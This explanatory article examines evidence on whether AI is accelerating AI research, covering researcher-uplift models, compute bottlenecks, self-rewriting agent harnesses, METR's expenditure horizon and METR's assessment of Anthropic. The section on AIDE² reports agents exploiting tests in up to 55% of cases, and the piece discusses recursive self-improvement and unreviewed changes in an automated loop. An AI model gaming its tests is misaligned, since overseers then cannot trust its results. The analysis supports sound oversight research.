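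| σ | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move the time they save on coding into the rest of their research, so it takes an enormous increase in coding speed to explain the eightfold output. If code is a good substitute, a much smaller increase in speed explains the same output, because people spend nearly all their time coding, and each extra line is worth more.

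Kwa points out that this stability is partly a coincidence, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output is about 7.4 times as high as before. The stability will not last if output keeps growing. With 20 times as much code, his equations give an uplift of 3.4 at a σ of 0.5 and 6.0 at a σ of 2.

The result also depends heavily on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed 50%, roughly the median of the figures people told him seemed reasonable. At a σ of 1, the uplift would be 1.9 if the share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range with records of how its staff spent their time before AI.

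Kwa expects AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code, so he lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66 under assumptions he considers plausible, with a central figure of 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and he gives several reasons the true uplift could be below 2.

AI may write more lines of code than people do for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' completed work contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83, near the middle of that range, gives a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of roughly 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than this adjustment. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the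 code at the start of that period.

Researchers may also produce code that works but hardly matters. Kwa has seen colleagues build a tool to display how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. His model accounts for some of this by making each additional piece of code worth less than the one before. But it also assumes that people stop coding when their time would be better spent elsewhere. If they carry on because coding with AI is fun, the model overstates the uplift.

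These objections lower the estimate more when combined. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6. But Kwa counts only AI's help with coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, his basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. An uplift of around 2 is quite plausible, but public data cannot rule out 1.5 or 3.

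Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up researchers would not show how much it speeds up their laboratory, which also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a laboratory's speed is proportional to its researchers' speed to the power of 0.55 and its compute to the power of 0.45. With compute held fixed, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes the laboratory 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the laboratory's speed would take an uplift of 3.5.

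This may explain why Anthropic, in April 2026, described AI's effect on its overall progress as well short of a doubling while its researchers reported much larger personal gains. The result depends on the exponent, however. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.55, the same uplift of 2.83 would be enough to double the laboratory's speed.

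## Testing by experiment whether compute limits the loop and gains compound

In Greenblatt's formula, 1% more research labour always makes a laboratory about 0.55% faster, even if a million AI researchers are already waiting for the same chips. If compute is a bottleneck, that figure falls towards zero as the number of researchers grows, and the software loop stalls.

### How far researchers can make up for missing chips

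A team of ten researchers with enough chips for twenty experiments a week might grow to a hundred people without getting more chips. If the only way to judge an idea is to test it, the team can still judge only twenty ideas a week, and the extra people add almost nothing. In that case, labour and compute are complements. But a hundred people could choose the twenty experiments more carefully, or shrink each one so that more fit on the same chips. The better this works, the closer labour and compute are to being substitutes.

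Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard economic formula:

research effort = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), which is the form Greenblatt uses. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1.

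| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500.5 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour alone cannot raise effort above a ceiling. That ceiling is 2 at a σ of 0.5 but 512 at a σ of 0.9, so a loop that is certain to hit a compute bottleneck eventually could still produce a very large burst of progress first.

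Whitfill and Wu work out when a software loop with fixed compute and fully automated research keeps accelerating. In the notation of the Jones equation, the conditions are:

- σ above 1: λ/β must exceed 1, as in the model without experimental compute.
- σ equal to 1: (1−γ) · λ/β must exceed 1.
- σ below 1: β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises.

The last condition would allow a fixed human staff to produce an explosion without any AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible. The middle condition is also hard to meet. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, λ/β must exceed 3, but the estimates for language models in the earlier table ranged from 1.0 to 2.1.

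### Opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the companies should have bought much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

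The first version of the analysis counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

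The same history can support both answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages and a company buys 100 times as much of it per employee. The ratio of compute to labour has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest training runs have also grown 1,000-fold. An experiment at that size costs 100 times as much as before relative to wages, and the company can afford only a tenth as many per employee. The ratio of experiments to labour has fallen by the square root of the price change, so σ is 0.5.

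Whether compute limits the loop therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers who learn from small runs and extrapolate. If the smallest informative run stays at a thousandth of full size, extrapolating doesn't change σ, because small runs grow along with large ones. If AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from tiny runs, compute becomes less of a bottleneck.

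The data cannot settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, which has to be measured for the second version. The ratio is also in doubt, since the 2024 estimate for OpenAI cited earlier implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

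If raw compute were the right measure, as the first version assumes, adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis should have left σ unchanged, but it reversed the result. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Even perfect data from these years would cover only companies whose staff and chips grew together, whereas an automated laboratory might have a thousand times the labour on the same chips.

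### Giving teams random budgets

A laboratory could create the missing variation by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. In the simplest design, one group of teams keeps its usual resources, another gets twice the labour, a third gets twice the compute, and a fourth gets both.

Doubling the labour may be too small a change. With a γ of 0.5, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Differences in luck and talent between teams could easily hide that gap. With ten times the labour, effort rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

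No company is likely to give random teams ten times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues propose AI labour as a cheaper replacement, and agents also suit the larger design because a team can run a hundred of them as easily as ten. The experimenters would have to set separate compute budgets for running agents and for testing ideas, since otherwise adding agents would leave less compute for experiments. The experiment would measure the effect of adding agents rather than people, but that is the effect needed to forecast the automated loop.

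The cheapest option on their list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But managers would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain by intuition, and the surveys of uplift give little reason to trust such judgements.

Ho and Whitfill, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite on the compute bottleneck, proposed related experiments in 2025. One would randomise researchers' compute budgets and count the algorithmic improvements that follow. Another would test how well methods found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Other controlled experiments would separate progress in algorithms from progress in data.

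The main objection to all these trials is that affordable experiments use small models, and some advances save a different share of compute at large scale than at small scale. A team short of chips might find many tricks that work only on a tiny model, and the trial would then overstate how well labour can substitute for compute. Small experiments can also miss a compute bottleneck altogether, because each run needs so little compute. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors to a contest in training a small language model, where a full training run takes two minutes. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

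Discoveries made on small models do sometimes transfer to larger ones. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the same contest, and developers have since used it in a model with a trillion parameters. A trial could therefore retest a random sample of each team's discoveries at increasing sizes and score only the gains that remain. Only the few companies that train leading models can afford the last step, a test at that size.

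### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's restrictions of August 2026 were nearly a natural experiment, because a security concern rather than a research decision changed how the company could use its chips. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined the model to research environments with higher security. Over the next week, compute for Astra-class models fell 59.2% and compute for other models rose 17.2%, which is the 85% offset mentioned earlier.

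Together these figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in question, and that total use fell by only about 2%. So chips can move between projects within days. Researchers evidently had other work ready to run, as one would expect when compute is scarce. A rule that restricts one model may therefore do little to reduce the total compute a company uses for research.

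The figures are much weaker evidence about research output, because a chip counts the same whether it runs the company's most promising experiment or the best one still permitted. If the replacement experiments were worth half as much, a good deal of progress was lost even though the chips stayed busy. Because total compute hardly changed, the episode also does not test how well researchers cope with less compute.

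The comparison week was also unusual because OpenAI had shut down part of its training system on 20 July, and most of the Astra compute between then and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. The data cover only reinforcement learning, and a single week is too short for most research to produce results. A more informative study would compare teams that relied on Astra with teams that did not, by how many of their improvements the company adopted over several months.

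### Agents that rewrite agents

It is easier to test on a small scale whether gains compound than whether compute limits the loop. Several groups have built closed loops in which an agent rewrites the program that runs an agent. This program, called the harness, controls what the underlying model sees, which attempts it builds on and how it checks them. The model itself stays the same.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AIDE², built at the company Weco AI. In its inner loop, an agent has a fixed dollar budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. The agent sees a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution, which the system grades on hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier results and proposes a new version of the inner agent. The system keeps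 the new version only if its average grade on hidden data beats the best so far.

AIDE² ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The best agent divided its effort among several strategies and worked from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter.

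When a system picks the best of a hundred noisy scores, some of the winner's lead is luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. They separately tested for cheating by checking whether faster chip code still helped in a real training program. The share of cases in which the agent exploited the test fell from 55% to 32%.

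These improvements are real, but they do not establish that the gains compound, because the human-built agent, rather than the agent being improved, made all the rewrites in the main run.

Other systems also modify the agent that makes the improvements. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that an agent editing its own code went from solving 17% to 53% of a sample of programming problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which produces modified versions of itself, and archives them for later versions to build on. This design relies on better coding agents also being better at rewriting themselves. That link is weaker for other tasks, since an agent that gets better at assessing scientific papers may not get better at programming.

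Hyperagents, a successor from Meta, the University of British Columbia and others, addresses this by combining the part that proposes changes and the part that does the task in one program. According to The Decoder, the system can then rewrite its own method of improvement and gets better at finding improvements. But a rising score alone doesn't prove that the improver is getting better, because AIDE² produced seven successive gains with an improver that never changed.

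### Is the improved agent a better improver?

In the decisive test, experimenters give the original improver and the improved agent the same starting program, budget and number of attempts. Later gains are usually harder to find, so if the improved agent started from a better program, it could add less even if it were the better improver. The experimenters then compare the two resulting agents on hidden tasks that were not used in selection.

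Srikanth and colleagues ran most of this test, which they call the ignition test. They used the best agent from the first 50 steps of their main run as the improver in three new runs, and kept the human-built agent as the improver in three others. All six runs started from the same program and lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one.

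The improved agent got close to its final average after about 20 steps, while its rival took about 40. If that difference is real, it could matter a great deal, because reaching the same point in half the steps shortens the loop's generation time. But Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each side had only three runs. More runs and a full test of every final agent on outside benchmarks would have cost too much, so they compared the improvers only by the grades used for selection.

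The tasks may have left little room for improvement, since both groups ended at about 0.78, almost exactly where the main run had ended. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a general limit of self-editing agents, whose improvement slows or stalls once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. A fair ignition test therefore needs tasks on which both improvers still have much room to improve.

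Success would still be a limited result, because AIDE² did not change its models. But the test costs far less than training a new model, and a clear failure would be informative, since the harness is a part of the system that agents can rewrite and test within hours.

### What an agent's improvements would have cost in human labour

The ignition test compares one agent with another, while METR's "expenditure horizon" compares agents with people. The horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more for the same money below that budget, and people achieve more above it.

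METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews and an AI judge to estimate that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up in a retest. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of that gain was good enough to accept and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR estimates that all human work on the contest was worth roughly $250,000.

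The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises from $3,300 to $14,400. If it costs them $1,000, the horizon drops to $120, slightly below that of GPT-5.5. Other errors could make the horizon too low or too high. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting record, which left fewer improvements to find, but the models may have trained on the contest. METR's software also wasted compute, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The study tested agents working alone, so it does not measure how much they help people.

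METR also found that the human effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, this means β was close to zero, so the return to research was very high. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its figures leave out the work behind ideas that contestants borrowed from published research.

### Picking the low apples

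If an agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget, it might seem that running it ten times would beat $10,000 of human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it often does not. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree and an agent to a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

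h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples the robot can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person, with r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.1 per thousand dollars.

| Amount spent | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
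|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400. Doubling the agents' budget from $5,000 to $10,000 gains almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on agents and everything after that on people.

In this model, a new generation of agents speeds up research only temporarily. Progress jumps while the agents make the discoveries they are capable of, then returns to the human pace until a more capable generation arrives. If releases were frequent, the jumps would look like steady acceleration. The standard loop equation cannot represent this pattern because it describes the state of knowledge with a single number, efficiency, and so treats easy and deep discoveries alike. The model also implies that an agent will look weaker when tested on any problem that similar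 agents have already worked on.

METR's curves have roughly the shape that the model predicts, with quick early gains followed by a plateau. But the model leaves out experimental compute, and it assumes that finding one improvement never makes another easier to find. In practice, a human discovery such as a new AI model design gives agents new details to tune.

The best results that agents can reach are also improving quickly. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest, scored by how much of a fixed gap each model closed. Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's study, closed 39.4% of the gap, while Fable 5 closed 81.7%. Fable 5 passed Opus 4.8's best result within a day and kept finding improvements for more than a week. METR points out that if agents stop falling behind people at large budgets, the expenditure horizon no longer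 exists. If that happened throughout AI research, many definitions would count the work as automated.

In the apple-picking model, the loop can sustain itself if each generation of agents improves the next by more than it was improved. Cunningham and Shetty measure improvement by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. If one doubling of that length lets agents find enough improvements for 1.2 further doublings, the gains grow with every generation. If it leads to only 0.8, the gains shrink, and all the doublings, including the first, add up to five, a 32-fold increase in task length. Which case applies depends on the number of undiscovered improvements just above the agents' present reach, which no one has counted.

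## Watching a laboratory for acceleration

Experiments test one part of the loop at a time, usually on small models. A laboratory's records cover the whole loop and can show whether progress is speeding up. It is harder to show that AI is the cause, because staff, chips and methods change at the same time.

### What a laboratory would have to record

The records in this table would help most.

| What to record | What it helps to measure | What is public |
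|---|---|---|
| Test scores of every model, released or not, and the date staff could first use it | Pace of progress, generation time | Scores and dates for released models |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, for each stage of training | Algorithmic efficiency | Outside estimates, mostly for pre-training |
| Research spending on people, experiments and internal agents | Research effort | Scattered figures, such as OpenAI's agent-workdays |
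| How researchers divide their time | Uplift | Surveys and a few company polls |
| Changes that no person reviewed, and the harm they caused | Human control of the loop | Accounts of single incidents |

Some of these figures are misleading on their own. Compute's share of research spending, for example, should rise as AI takes over work from salaried staff, but it also rises when a company runs more experiments. If a company spends $40 million on salaries and $60 million on chips, then spends another $100 million on chips for experiments, compute's share rises from 60% to 80% without any automation. Reporting compute spending on agents and on experiments separately would distinguish the two causes.

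Cunningham and colleagues also suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI-assisted research improves, and Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times. Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that companies do not report on automation systematically. Each company chooses its own figures, and nobody can convert Anthropic's lines of code into OpenAI's agent-workdays.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

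Anthropic let METR examine many of these records between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of the data. METR saw test scores of unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, spending on internal agents, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

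Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team shared this judgement.

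The finding went against expectations. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to speed up overall progress. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it unlikely that wishful thinking led METR to see an acceleration in the data.

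METR also saw no limit on ideas, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How test scores become a rate of progress

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

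The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa explains that the interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

Suppose a model answers 50% of a benchmark's questions, its successor a year later answers 90%, and the next model a year after that answers 99%. How much ability improved each year depends on how hard the remaining questions are. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the second year's improvement is 18% smaller than the first's. If it follows a logistic curve, which has more very hard questions, the second year's improvement is 9% larger. The same scores can therefore indicate a slowdown or an acceleration.

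The estimate also depends on which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure without the other laboratories' models is higher than Anthropic's, according to Infobae, because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

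### A steeper trend or a single jump

A year of fast growth can come from a steeper trend or from one unusually good model. If an index has been rising by 15 points a year and then rises by 29, the pace may have nearly doubled, or one model may have added 14 points on top of the old pace. The next year's growth would show which happened, because the faster pace would add another 29 points and the old pace only 15.

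Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company's researchers were using by March 2026, could have caused such a jump. As thezvi grants, one could argue from the released models alone that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make this less plausible because they came later and kept up the faster pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

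A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. dprkay used Claude to refit METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, and the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Another version delayed the change by ten weeks, because researchers need time to put a new model to use, and the ratio was 1.69. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

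| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, including other laboratories' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) |

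All these estimates are above 1, but they come from largely the same scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The date of the change is another source of error. If METR chose October 2025 because the scores seem to bend there, the confidence interval is too narrow, since chance alone makes some month in any noisy series look like a turning point. It would be safer to choose the date without looking at the scores, such as the day when most staff first had a model that could do a large share of their coding.

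Unreleased models also need to be dated by the same event as released ones. METR had the date each model became available to most employees, which puts both kinds on one timeline. If an analyst instead dated older models by their public release, two months after staff got them, and the newest models by their first internal use, a year of progress between an old model and a new one would seem to take ten months. The pace would then look 1.2 times as fast as it was.

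Missing models could also distort the trend. Apart from Models 2 to 4, The Indian Express mentions only one unreleased model, from 2022. If Anthropic also had stronger unreleased models in mid-2025 that the series leaves out, the recent climb starts too low and looks too steep.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, a pace of 29 is a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

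The index may also favour Anthropic, because the company built it and because it consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, which developers can train for directly. Epoch AI's independent index reduces this concern somewhat. In a comment on METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that Epoch AI's index also shows Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025, even when only released models are counted.

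But whether AI appears to have accelerated can still depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined the earlier acceleration of 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Unlike Epoch AI's other measures, an index based on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The difference may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. An acceleration on the AECI may therefore partly reflect what Anthropic trains for.

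METR also lists reasons it could have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further recently, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute did grow, but compute that multiplies by the same factor every year adds the same number of points every year, so it would make the line steeper only if its growth rate rose.

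By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If AECI points are worth about the same, a rough calculation suggests that raising the pace from 15 to 29 points a year through compute alone would take about three extra doublings a year. A company that had been tripling its training compute every year would have to increase it about 26-fold a year instead. METR would almost certainly have noticed such a change in Anthropic's records.

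METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other causes add 0.2, so without AI Anthropic would now be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

To make such an estimate, METR has to judge how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Since ideas normally get harder to find, progress might have slowed to 0.9 times the old pace, in which case AI would be responsible for 110% of the acceleration.

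Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic let METR publish. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but would not explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role at the start.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. AI mostly assists people rather than working alone. Not every researcher considered AI the main cause of the acceleration, though. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, one as probably the biggest cause and the other as one of the two biggest. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI that Anthropic redacted.

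The 12-fold personal gain that staff reported in October was an average from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. According to The Indian Express, it was double the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The most developed rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic may have learned later than OpenAI how to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI's pace on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models in 2024, then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace doubled in much the same way. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because agents were still too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why the second should have a different cause.

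This explanation is harder to dismiss than hiring or a single breakthrough, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted. A method that turns more compute into better reasoning can keep adding points for as long as the company keeps adding compute. The explanation would also fit the lower estimate of 1.4 when other laboratories are included, since some of them had sped up before October 2025.

METR's finding about training compute may or may not rule this out. Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, as before, but the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 45% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows ninefold a year. METR had compute figures for separate kinds of training and may have ruled out such a shift, but readers cannot check this in the public version. Such a shift would also have to end eventually. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's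 share of training compute may already be too large to double again.

Later data could help distinguish the explanations. If Anthropic has only caught up with OpenAI's methods, its pace should stay at about twice the old rate, then fall once those methods yield few further gains. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should rise further as the assistants improve, and other laboratories using equally good assistants should speed up too. Comparing teams within Anthropic would be a more direct test, provided that the teams that adopted AI early were not already the fastest.

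### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment and writes in a personal capacity.

The first step is to separate algorithms from training compute. Suppose a share s of the old pace came from growing compute, which AI has not sped up. To double the total, progress in algorithms must then become faster by a factor of

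(2 − s) / (1 − s)

This is 2.5 if compute accounted for a third of the old pace and 3 if it accounted for half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. Because METR's estimates are uncertain, Cotra then uses a range of 2 to 3.

Research speed also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and only labour grows, research speed rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labour.

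Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. An uplift that doubles the pace in January will no longer be enough to double it in October, so the uplift has to keep rising. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress is roughly 10, though this is very uncertain. At that level, each researcher would get ten days of work done in one, which is worth more than having ten people who must coordinate.

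Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak evidence, since neither number is precise and the staff figure comes from emoji votes.

Kwa's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 fits less well with a doubling by October. He put the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5. If labour and compute are equally important, that would make algorithmic progress 1.58 times as fast and total progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The gap may exist because uplift rose steeply with the new internal models, because AI helps a lot with work other than coding, or because AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

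The square root also holds only if labour can substitute fairly well for experiments. If compute is a tighter bottleneck, even a very large uplift may not double the pace. Confirmation that AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic would therefore be evidence that compute is not yet a tight limit there.

### What the public versions left out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where it had relied on redacted material but not what the material was. METR writes that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of this evidence.

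ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for much of the company's safety work. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

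Both reasons are plausible, but neither makes the hidden evidence stronger for a reader. Anthropic could have let another group, also bound to secrecy, examine the full report and publish only whether it agreed.

METR has some independence from the companies it examines. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. Fast progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to say whether the company stood to gain from higher or lower numbers.

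METR had been asking for better evidence since May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Besides the weak staff survey, METR criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

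The November assessment addressed part of that criticism. Outsiders had now examined the internal data, and the analysis covered acceleration from AI that only assists people. But most readers still could not see the most important evidence.

The August risk report shows how much a public summary can leave out. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of the speed-up of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

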